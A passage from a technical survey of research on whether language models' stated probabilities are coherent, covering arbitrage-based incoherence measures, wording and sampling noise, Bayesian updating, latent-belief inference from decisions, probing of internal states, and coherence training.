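Larger bets would earn more, so Andrews and Sarkar limited the total size of the bets. If a bettor places a stake b on an event with probability p, the profit is b(1 − p) if the event happens and −bp if it doesn't. Selling a ticket counts as a negative stake. The arbitrage profit is the largest total profit that a bettor can guarantee when the absolute values of the stakes sum to at most one. In the example, it is 0.0111.

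The same number is also the distance to coherence, if distance means the largest change to any one answer. Raising each of the two narrow answers by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes the three coherent, and no coherent set of answers is closer.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each date. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate session.

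All 15 models were incoherent to some degree, but the average arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005.

A model that answered 50% to all 14 questions would have an arbitrage profit of 0.25, because its answers for the four ranges would sum to 200% and each would have to fall by 25 points. Mistral Small 3.2's profit was close to that.

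Under PT+N and the Bayesian sampler, the average answers have an arbitrage profit of exactly d/2 on these events. The answers for the four ranges sum to 1 + 2d, so they must fall by an average of d/2 to sum to 1. Lowering each of them by d/2 and raising the answers for their complements by the same amount makes all 14 answers coherent. With d = 0.1, the profit would be 0.05. GPT-OSS-120B's profit is consistent with a d of at most about 0.004, so its answers here cannot reflect a pull toward the middle as large as the one found in people. The task may have prevented such a pull, because the model could count how many of the 60 listed returns fell in each range.

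The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. But more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The arbitrage profit on the 14 events also understates how incoherent a model is, because adding questions can raise the profit but never lower it. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks together, the profit from GPT-OSS-120B's answers rose. It was also higher when they kept the number of questions fixed but chose events that combined to form other events in the set.

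Irrelevant remarks had a large effect on GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The researchers tested seven short notes from the person asking, each placed before the question. Most of them significantly increased incoherence, including one about having had coffee and one about a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases, about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism and one that admitted ignorance and then added, "my gut says the probability is around 70%".

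A small shift is enough to produce an increase of this size. If the remark moves every answer a twentieth of the way toward 70%, the probabilities for the four ranges sum to 109% instead of 100%, which gives an arbitrage profit of 0.0225, about ten times the original. Optimism about a stock might be a reason to expect a higher return, but not to give probabilities that don't sum to 100%.

### Asking the same question again

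Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times and averaged the answers to find out how much of the incoherence was random. Averaging reduced the arbitrage profit only modestly, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times, even at temperature 1. So most of this model's incoherence does not come from chance in producing the answer, and it does not fit a mind that draws a few fresh items for each question.

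Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, found something similar in much smaller models. They simulated networks of agents that report probabilities to one another. They asked a model, in separate requests, for the probability of each of two outcomes, one of which had to be true, such as a token being red or blue. They converted every other probability in each request to refer to the outcome being asked about, so the two answers should have summed to one.

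Averages can be coherent even if individual answers are not. Suppose a model answers 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability to each of two questions whose answers should sum to one. Its average answers sum to one, but the sum of a random pair of answers is off by 0.3 on average. Imel and Qi therefore calculated the error for both random pairs and averages, using 80 answers to each request. For the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the error was 0.184 for random pairs and 0.168 for averages, even though the prompt included a record of which outcome had occurred. With the same record, Qwen3-4B repeated the same answer all 80 times for each request. Imel and Qi used a low temperature of 0.2, which would have suppressed much of the random variation.

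Averaging repeated answers didn't improve accuracy much either in one test of GPT-5.2. *PromptNCE* (2026) reports ten runs of the model's conditional probabilities for 50 pairs of associated words. The rankings from different runs correlated at 0.86 with each other but only at about 0.43 with the true ranking. Averaging all ten runs raised the correlation with the true ranking to 0.44.

### Asking for several estimates at once

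If a model keeps giving the same answer, a researcher can ask it for several different estimates in one reply and average them. Jhang did this in November 2026, weighting each estimate. For the birdwatching truck driver, the weighted average was 1.925%. The same model gave 2% when asked for a single number.

Asking for five estimates had no consistent benefit. Of the 45 tests Jhang specified in advance across five model configurations, 11 confirmed an effect in either direction, and only one effect was clearly larger than the smallest Jhang considered important. In that test, GPT-OSS-120B was told that an outcome had happened and then had to give its probability, which should be 100%. Asking for five estimates increased its error by about ten points, but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on the same task by about four. None of the tests confirmed that five estimates changed how much models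 overrated conjunctions.

In a later experiment, Jhang separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. When the prompt asked for weights, three measures of error rose by two to four points. But once a model had written its estimates and weights, using the weights instead of a plain average changed the results by less than 0.07 points. Asking for weights changed the numbers the model wrote, so a change in the average does not show how much of the original error was random.

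### All fourteen questions in one prompt

Andrews and Sarkar nearly eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence by asking about all 14 events in one prompt. The remaining incoherence was about as large as rounding would produce.

This could mean that the model has a coherent distribution, but that asking the questions in separate sessions distorts how it is expressed. In each session, the model has to interpret one question without seeing the others. When it sees all the questions together, it may express the same distribution without those distortions.

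An arbitrage profit of zero could also mean that the model uses arithmetic to make its answers consistent. Once it chooses any four probabilities that sum to one for the four ranges, it can calculate the other ten answers by addition. It could start with 25% for each range, or with numbers it would not repeat in another session, and the profit would still be zero. Andrews and Sarkar note that even a forecaster certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be coherent.

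The other prompts fit the second reading slightly better. Asking about an event and its complement together reduced incoherence, but asking about pairs of events with no such simple relation increased it. Extra questions alone therefore didn't help, and incoherence fell when the answers clearly should sum to one. The source could still be coherent, since related questions might also help a model interpret each one consistently.

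The model may also have answered all 14 questions from the same sample, which would keep the answers consistent. It could count the 60 days in the prompt once and use that count for every answer. Adding the counts to the prompt did make separate answers more coherent. But telling the model to count the returns itself and then apply its judgment made them much less coherent, perhaps because it miscounted or adjusted each estimate differently.

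Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with forecasting questions about politics, technology and other subjects. They tested three models on 30 sets of related questions. For nearly every combination of model and probability rule, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book when the questions were asked in separate chats. When the questions were asked within one dialogue, only three sets did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one for Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation that underlies their answers across separate chats.

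Jhang's results on conjunctions suggest the same. When the questions were in separate calls, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the conjunction a probability 2.3 to 3.4 points higher relative to its less likely part.

To decide between the readings, researchers could ask a model the full set of questions in many sessions, varying the wording and order. A model that only makes its numbers add up could give a different coherent distribution each time. A coherent source would have much better support if the distribution stayed the same and one simple distortion of it also predicted the answers from single-question sessions. Researchers could also test whether one hidden belief predicts a model's decisions, as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) does.

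### Why rewording differs from repeating

An answer can depart from a coherent value because of a lasting error, the wording of the question, or chance in the choice of tokens. When a researcher repeats the same prompt, only the choice of tokens varies. Averaging the answers, however many there are, therefore does not remove the effect of the wording.

Rewording a request can change a model's answer much more than repeating it does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that look at images of a task and score the progress made. Ten repeats of the same request had an average standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.52 across rewordings of the instruction. These scores are not probabilities, but the same distinction between the two kinds of noise applies. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) removes chance by always choosing the most probable token,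 so any disagreement between paraphrases must come from the model's response to the wording.

GPT-OSS-120B's five identical answers therefore do not prove that it would still be incoherent if the questions were reworded. Each of the 14 questions was worded differently, and accidental effects of the wording could make the answers incoherent in the same way every time. In Imel and Qi's small models, wording was not enough to explain the incoherence. The sum of two answers that should have added up to one was off by two to ten times as much as a paraphrase changed a single answer.

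### Splitting a gap into noise and persistent incoherence

Potash measured incoherence with the law of total probability. It extends the identity for ice and frost to any number of states z, of which exactly one must hold:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

where the sum covers all the states. In one of Potash's items, three news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The sources can be careful or careless. According to the numbers in the prompt, one of them, a gazette, has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

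Potash asked for each of these five probabilities in a separate call. The model's direct answer for P(X) should equal the value D that its other four answers imply. The residual r is the difference between the two in log-odds:

r = log[P(X)/(1 − P(X))] − log[D/(1 − D)]

If a model answers 35% directly and its other answers imply 30.7%, the residual is 0.20 in log-odds. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%.

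To measure the effect of wording, Potash asked some items in three versions, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". For item i and wording k, the residual is

r(i, k) = μ(i) + e(i, k)

where μ(i) is the item's persistent residual and e(i, k) is noise with variance σ². Potash estimates σ² from how much the three residuals of an item differ. Averaging them reduces the noise variance to σ²/3 but does not remove it, so the remainder has to be subtracted:

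persistent residual = √(mean of r̄(i)² − σ²/3)

Here r̄(i) is the item's average residual over the three wordings. Suppose every item had residuals of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. The average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.09, so the persistent residual is √(0.2² − 0.09/3) = 0.10. If the residuals were instead 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the average would still be 0.2, but the persistent residual would be 0.198.

Potash asked each wording only once, so σ also includes randomness from token sampling. To separate the two kinds of noise, a researcher would have to repeat each wording several times.

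### Results for seven models

All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Brackets in the table show 95% intervals, and a positive lean means direct answers tend to be higher than the other answers imply.

| Model | Average size of residual | Persistent residual | Noise (σ) | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 [0.06, 0.11] | 0.08 [0.02, 0.13] | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 [0.07, 0.17] | 0.00 [0.00, 0.14] | 0.34 | +0.01 |
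| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 [0.10, 0.21] | 0.27 [0.10, 0.40] | 0.30 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 [0.15, 0.27] | 0.21 [0.00, 0.32] | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 [0.19, 0.34] | 0.28 [0.10, 0.40] | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 [0.20, 0.33] | 0.11 [0.00, 0.25] | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 [0.27, 0.49] | 0.35 [0.15, 0.48] | 0.64 | +0.14 |

The first column covers 90 items in one wording, and the other columns cover only the reworded items. The persistent residual also gives extra weight to large values. DeepSeek's persistent residual is therefore larger than its average residual, because the model was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

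GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to coherent, with average gaps of less than two percentage points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek, the interval for the persistent residual excludes zero, so random variation alone does not explain their incoherence.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual and similar noise, but Potash's formula attributes most of GLM's incoherence to noise, and attributes a much larger share of Gemini's than of GLM's to persistent error. If this is right, averaging over many wordings would make GLM fairly coherent but leave Gemini with most of its persistent gap.

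The evidence for this contrast is thin, because the estimates come from only 83 instances of the law in 57 reworded items. The two models' intervals mostly overlap. Before the subtraction, the typical size of the three-wording averages was about 0.33 for GLM and 0.40 for Gemini, so most of the apparent difference depends on how precisely Potash could estimate the noise. The three openings are also very similar, so some of the "persistent" incoherence might disappear with more varied wordings.

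### What kind of error persists

The persistent residuals mostly differ from item to item. In every model except GLM, the lean shared across items accounts for at most a sixth of the squared persistent residual. The direction of the lean also differs between models. On claims with several linked parts, Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers were higher than their other answers implied, as they would be in a model that overrates conjunctions. Gemini's were lower, by 0.32 on average when the prompt described the evidence only in words. Potash infers that the errors come from each model's own training rather than from a heuristic they all share.

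A general pull toward the middle would explain little of this. In PT+N, average answers satisfy the law of total probability exactly. In the Bayesian sampler with d = 0.1, the direct answer for the textile plant would average 34.6%, and the other average answers would imply 33.5%, a residual of 0.05 in log-odds. The residual can be larger if a rare state makes the event much more likely, but the sampler would have to apply the same adjustment to every item. Errors that vary in direction between items are harder to reconcile with a coherent source and a single readout.

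Some of these incoherent answers are plainly reasoning errors. One item listed 300 batteries from two production lines and asked what percentage would keep their capacity if all of them received fast charging. GLM's other answers implied the correct figure, 27.5%, but its direct answer was 37.5%. That was the rate among batteries that had actually received fast charging, most of which came from the newer line. DeepSeek made the same mistake with slow charging. Both models had answered every component question correctly but used the wrong method for the direct question.

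All the models were nearly coherent when the problem was simple and the prompt supplied every number. They were less coherent when they had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers, and especially when they had to combine several linked claims. Haiku's average residual was 0.11 for verbal descriptions of a machine fault but 0.80 for verbal evidence about linked claims.

Within each model, larger residuals also came with less accurate direct answers, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 between residual size and error. Part of this link is arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same probability differ by 0.6, at least one must be wrong by 0.3 or more. A large residual can therefore flag an unreliable answer even when the true probability is unknown, but it does not identify which estimate is wrong. When residuals were large, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the combined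 answer was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek.

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote only 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. When Potash compared wordings of the same item within a model, the wordings that led to more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers. If each stretch of reasoning worked like another draw from a coherent source, longer reasoning should have made the answers more coherent.

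### Incoherence in learning from evidence

Models can also update probabilities inconsistently after new evidence. Suppose a model gives a pump a 20% chance of having a worn bearing. It puts the chance of low pressure at 90% if the bearing is worn and 30% if it isn't. If the pressure turns out to be low, the model should raise the chance of a worn bearing to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 43%.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) studied such updates and called their deviation from Bayes' rule the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, the method compares a model's update with the one Bayes' rule would give, based on the model's own initial probabilities and its own judgments of how likely the evidence is under each of four hypotheses. Chen and colleagues tried several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian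 updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic.

The heuristic updates often led to better performance on the tasks than exact calculation from the models' own numbers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities are inaccurate. In the pump example, if low pressure actually occurs in 10% of pumps with a sound bearing, the correct answer is 69%. An answer of 65% would contradict the model's own figure of 30% but would be much closer to the truth than the coherent answer of 43%. Potash likewise found that the value implied by a model's other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases.

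*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) explains that the order of the evidence can matter too. If a model's probabilities behaved like beliefs, rearranging the evidence should make little difference, and the combined effect of two pieces should be predictable from their separate effects. For the Qwen3 model without written reasoning, the combined effect differed from the prediction by about 7.5 decibans, or a factor of nearly six in the odds. Further training reduced this inconsistency.

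Written reasoning helped in Filbry and colleagues' experiments. In one, models tried to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and the researchers compared each update with the one implied by the model's own judgments of the answers. The updates soon departed from Bayes' rule when models did not write out their reasoning, but Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it did. This is compatible with Potash's finding about length, because all seven of Potash's models wrote out some reasoning. A model may need some reasoning to combine its judgments correctly, but writing more may not make it more coherent.

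## Inferring one belief from many answers of a language model

Tests based on arbitrage or total probability compare a model's answers about several related events. Researchers can also ask many questions about one event and check whether a single hidden belief accounts for all the answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) does this with nine language models. It starts from interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has a belief if people can predict its actions well by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. The paper tests how well such predictions work but doesn't argue that interpretationism is correct.

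### One hidden number per case

In their first set of cases, Smolin and Wilder gave a language model the profiles of 500 patients from an American health survey and used 16 prompts to ask about each patient's risk of chronic kidney disease. Three prompts asked how likely the disease was, either as a number from 0 to 1, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these asked only whether to screen the patient, and the rest gave a probability threshold for screening, the payoffs of a bet, or the relative severity of the two possible errors.

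Many of these decisions are equivalent. Under a rule to screen anyone with at least a 10% risk, deciding whether to screen a patient is equivalent to deciding whether to take a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. It is also equivalent to deciding whether to screen when a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary screening.

The second set had 500 moments from games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. The third had 500 pairs of conditions from social science experiments, and the model had to predict which condition in each pair produced the higher average.

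Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the event is true. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula amounts to

log-odds of acting = s × [log-odds(z) − log-odds(t)]

Here t is the belief at which the model acts half the time, and s shows how sharply its choices change around that point. With t = 20%, the chance of acting is:

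| Hidden belief (z) | s = 0.5 | s = 2 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 62% | 88% | over 99.9% |

The language model's stated probability has mean z and variance z(1 − z)/(φ + 1), where φ measures precision. The variance follows the same curve as in the random-sample version of PT+N, with φ + 1 in place of the sample size. Here the curve is an assumption, so a good fit would not show that the language model draws samples.

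Without further restrictions, a single number z could encode any behaviour. For example, its first 16 decimals could list the 16 answers. To prevent this, Smolin and Wilder require that a higher z always makes acting more likely, and that the answers vary independently once z is fixed.

These restrictions draw on conditions that Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derived in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If a roughly rational agent's stated probability is its real belief, its actions should carry no further information about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 20% risk of illness, but 30% of those it would treat turn out to be ill, compared with 10% of the others. The model's decisions are then based partly on information that its stated probability leaves out. The paper reports such discrepancies in four medical settings, though they were small for the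 strongest models.

### Predicting the answers held back

Smolin and Wilder first estimated s and t for each question from a set of training cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the probability answers from the decisions.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models, whose choices depended only weakly on z. Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible curve did not noticeably improve the predictions.

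In a harder test, the researchers fitted the formula to two of the three ways of describing a decision (thresholds and costs, for example) and predicted answers to the third. They also fitted it to two sets of cases and predicted answers to the third. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked nearly all pairs correctly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance.

These results are strong, but several processes could produce them. Every prompt about kidney disease asked the model to reason before answering, so each time it could have estimated the risk from the patient's age and medical history, written the estimate down and applied the rule in the prompt. Its answers would agree because it repeated a reliable calculation, even if it stored no belief between sessions. Whether the model stores a belief or recalculates the risk each time may not matter for predicting its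 behaviour.

Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the same decision was described as a bet. A model might give an event a 60% chance but reject a bet on it that pays two to one. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model can still have one underlying degree of belief but convert it into answers on a different scale for each kind of question. This resembles a coherent source with several readouts. These framing effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they compared.

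The method assumes that a model's stated probabilities average to z, so z includes any distortion in them and is not an underlying probability in the sense of PT+N. If a model moved every stated answer a fifth of the way from its underlying probability toward 50%, an underlying probability of 5% would give a z of 14%. If its decisions still followed the underlying probability, a model told to act at 10% would start acting at a z of 18%. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones, so there is little sign of a distortion that affects only its stated probabilities. This comparison would not detect a distortion that affected its decisions equally.

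For the best models, the single stated probability predicted nearly as well as all the other answers together, achieving more than 90% of their performance above chance. For example, if 15 answers ranked 92% of pairs correctly, the stated probability alone would rank at least 88% correctly. Weaker models' stated probabilities summarized their other answers noticeably less well.

### The model or one run of it

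A language model's written reasoning differs from run to run, and its belief might change with the reasoning. To test this, Smolin and Wilder asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about 30 cases per domain without requiring a number. They collected five texts for each case, then returned each text to the model five times and asked for a probability, which gave 25 answers per case.

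About half the variation among the answers to a case depended on which reasoning text preceded the answer. If the share were exactly half, averaging 25 answers that follow the same text would reduce the typical error to 72% of that of a single answer, compared with 20% if each answer followed a new text.

The reasoning text resembles the considerations that happen to come to mind in an opinion interview. But Zaller and Feldman had only correlations between people's remarks and answers, because they could not make the same person have the same thoughts again. Smolin and Wilder could replay a text exactly and change nothing else, so if the answers after two texts differ consistently, the texts must cause the difference.

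It is less clear that the model weighed the reasons in the text, which Zaller and Feldman's response axiom would require. The first prompt was a question about how likely the event was, so some texts may already have contained a verdict such as "fairly likely", which a later answer could just turn into a number. Researchers could test this by removing the verdicts, or by replacing one reason in a text and checking whether the probability moves in the expected direction.

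The other half of the variation arose after the first text, for example in further reasoning or in the choice of the final number. The share also does not measure how much the answers vary in total. It could be one half whether the answers range from 58% to 62% or from 20% to 80%.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder collected 20 reasoning texts per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers given after one text usually helped predict answers given after another, but answers given after the same text were better predictors, sometimes much better. So the belief depends partly on the trained model and the facts of the case, which roughly determine the answers, and partly on the reasoning in each run, which shifts them.

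If researchers test coherence by asking about "cold" and "rainy and cold" in separate sessions, the model may reason to a different view of the weather in each. They could instead have the model generate one text about the weather, then ask each question in a separate branch that continues from it. If the answers became coherent, differences in reasoning would explain much of the earlier incoherence. Any incoherence that remained would need another explanation.

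### Why one belief per event is not enough

A single hidden number can predict every answer about one event even if the model's beliefs about related events are incoherent. In one Werewolf game, a player called Alex faces six other surviving players, two of whom are werewolves, so the six players' probabilities of being a werewolf must sum to 200%. If a model gave each player 50%, the sum would be 300%, yet the 50% might perfectly predict how the model votes and bets on each player. Smolin and Wilder asked about only one player per case, so their test could not detect such incoherence.

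A model may therefore act consistently on each of its probabilities and still fail Potash's test of total probability across related questions. Researchers could combine the two kinds of test by inferring a separate z for each of the six players and checking the sum. Each z would draw on 16 answers, so random error would affect this sum less than it affects a sum of six single answers. But if the sum were too high, the cause could still be either the model's beliefs or the way it turns them into stated probabilities.

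### Recovering probabilities from internal states

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ambiguity affects any test based on answers. Looking inside the model might resolve it. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths tried this in 2025 with dice questions, and recovered probabilities from Gemma 2 that were more coherent than the ones it stated.

For each question, they took the embedding, the long list of numbers with which Gemma represents a text internally, from the last step before Gemma chose its reply. A second network compressed the embedding to ten numbers and learned to rebuild it from them. The network also had to rebuild the embedding of the opposite question, such as "a number other than 5" instead of "a 5", by reversing the sign of the first number. The first number therefore had to encode what changes between a question and its opposite.

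Zhu and colleagues read the first number, L, as log-odds and converted it to a probability:

P = e^L/(1 + e^L)

If L is 1.1, P is 75%, and if L is −1.1, P is 25%. Opposite values of L always give probabilities that sum to 100%. In the tests, however, the network calculated L separately for each of the two questions, using that question's embedding. The two values were not always opposites, so the two probabilities might not sum to 100%.

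The network learned from 1,728 questions and their opposites, and the test used 480 pairs about other combinations of dice. With a version of Llama 3.1, the method reduced the average incoherence on the training questions from 24 points to 7. For both models, the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the stated ones.

Changing the prompt worked better. When the prompt gave Gemma a question and its opposite together and let it reason before answering, its probabilities almost always summed to 100%, and their average squared error fell from 0.093 to 0.07. The reasoning may have improved the estimates, so the result doesn't show that Gemma already had the better probabilities.

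### Can imposed coherence show that coherence was there?

Recovered probabilities of opposite events can sum to nearly 100% and still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure with embeddings from several of Gemma's layers. At an early layer, the sums missed 100% by only 1.4 points on the training questions, compared with 2.3 points at the final layer, yet the recovered probabilities had a correlation of −0.47 with the true ones. Requiring the sums to be 100% does not rule out reversed probabilities, because turning every 20% into 80% and every 80% into 20% leaves the sums unchanged.

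An older method had the same weakness. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's knowledge without using any correct answers. It presents each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trains a small function p on the model's internal states to minimise

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

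The first term penalises pairs that don't sum to one, and the second penalises hedging.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this formula perfectly. If p(yes) is 1 and p(no) is 0 whenever the property is present, and the reverse whenever it is absent, both terms are zero, even if the property has nothing to do with truth.

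They also showed that this happens in practice by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. In many training runs, contrast-consistent search learned to detect which word was present, and its accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance. Newer methods have similar problems. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that most methods picked up the political leaning of public statements even when the prompt asked whether the statements were true.

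The proof does not apply directly to the dice method, which must also rebuild whole embeddings, but the number recovered there might also partly reflect something other than probability. Rolling "a number other than 5" is usually more probable than rolling "a 5". A variable that depended only on whether a question contained the words "other than" would therefore change between opposite questions and correlate with the true probabilities. Comparing questions with the same wording would show how much of the correlation remains.

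These methods depend on what the model already represents. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a search for consistent labels failed to discover an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem corresponded to it. A successful recovery can therefore show that the model represents some relevant feature, but not that the feature was a coherent probability before the method imposed the rule.

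Opposite events are also a weak test of the source, because distorted judgments of them can still sum to 100%, as they do on average in PT+N. Zhu and colleagues propose imposing further rules, such as those for conjunctions. It would be more informative to impose only the rule for opposites and use the others as tests. If the recovered values for A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" satisfied an identity that the training did not use, the method could not have imposed that agreement directly.

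### Distance from coherence in belief stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured the coherence of internal probabilities without forcing them to be coherent. They were mainly interested in how stable a belief is alongside a model's other beliefs. A model might assign a high probability to "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes the first belief more fragile than its probability alone suggests.

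A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, gives each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither. "Neither" covers statements about invented things, such as a city that does not exist. The stability of a belief P is the share of other statements x, among those the model does not reject, for which the probability that "Given x, P" is true stays above a threshold. If it stays above the threshold for 80 of 100 such statements, the stability of P is 0.8.

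Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medicine uses and 0.74 for word definitions. A belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in stability. The researchers also paired beliefs of similar probability and challenged the models' answers in conversation. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but only 11 of these differences were clearly above zero.

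To test coherence, Dies and colleagues took three probabilities each for P, x and "Given x, P". These nine numbers are coherent if a single joint distribution over the possible states of P and x could produce them. The test uses a three-valued logic in which "Given x, P" is true only when P is true and x is not false. "Given x, P" therefore cannot be more probable than P, although in ordinary probability theory evidence can make P more probable.

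For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent. The distance from coherence is the typical change per number needed to reach the nearest coherent set. Its median was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions. Dies and colleagues describe these distances as modest.

Averaging over nine numbers can make a large violation look small. Suppose the probe puts P at 60% true, 20% false and 20% neither, x at 90%, 5% and 5%, and "Given x, P" at 78%, 10% and 12%. The 78% exceeds the permitted maximum by 18 points, but the distance is only 5.2 points, the same as the median for medicines. A low distance is also weaker evidence of coherence when a model is nearly certain of everything, because probabilities near 0 and 1 are coherent almost automatically. Potash left out such probabilities for this reason.

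The probe may add some coherence or incoherence of its own. Dies and colleagues trained it with correct labels, and the labels for conditional statements followed the same three-valued logic that they later used to judge coherence. They describe its outputs as estimates of how strongly a model supports a statement, not as direct observations of a single hidden set of probabilities. Their results therefore show that a trained probe can extract nearly coherent numbers from these models, but not that the models contain a coherent distribution.

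### Training models to decide coherently

Researchers can also train the language model itself. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models cases from 20 datasets, such as students at risk of dropping out. They asked each model five times for the probability of the event and averaged the answers. In a new session, they told the model how bad each possible mistake would be and asked for both a probability and a decision.

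Suppose the loss is 100 for supporting a student unnecessarily and 1,000 for failing to help a future dropout. A model should then recommend support whenever the probability of dropping out exceeds 100/(100 + 1,000), or 9.1%, so a model that gives a 20% chance should recommend it. If the two losses are swapped, the threshold becomes 90.9% and the same model should not recommend support. Its probability should stay at 20% in both cases, because the losses don't affect how likely the student is to drop out.

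The untrained models often failed at both steps. When they answered without written reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning the costs also shifted their probabilities by 16 to 24 points beyond what random variation would produce.

The researchers trained each model to give its own average probability and the decision that followed from it, never supplying the true outcome as the right answer. After training on short answers, the excess shift in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points. Decisions also improved, including on unfamiliar subjects, but 16% to 43% were still wrong when the test described costs in a way unlike anything in training. Training with written reasoning gave the most consistent decisions overall. Three of the larger models then made errors less than 2% of the time on familiar cost descriptions.

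Training seems partly to reveal a belief the models already had, because the target probability came from the models themselves, but the stability of that belief seems at least partly learned. The remaining shift in probabilities was two to three times as large on topics absent from training as on topics included in it. If training had only removed a general distortion in how the models expressed stable beliefs, the improvement should have carried over more fully to the new topics.

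The training also does not make beliefs about different events coherent with one another. If a model initially gave "cold" 30% and "rainy and cold" 35%, this method would teach it to keep both numbers and act on each. Its decisions would become more consistent, but its probabilities would still violate probability theory.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for changes inside the model in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. In each of five rounds, their models recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. A Bayesian program inferred the user's preferences, such as a dislike of stopovers, from these choices. One copy of Gemma 2 had been trained to imitate the program's recommendations, and another had been trained on the user's true choices.

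The first copy agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model performed close to chance. Probes could recover beliefs about the user's preferences from both trained copies, more accurately from the first, but not from the original. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that training on the program's recommendations created the beliefs. The original model may have had beliefs that the probes missed, since a linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form, but the results make it more likely that training created the beliefs in this task than that it revealed existing ones.

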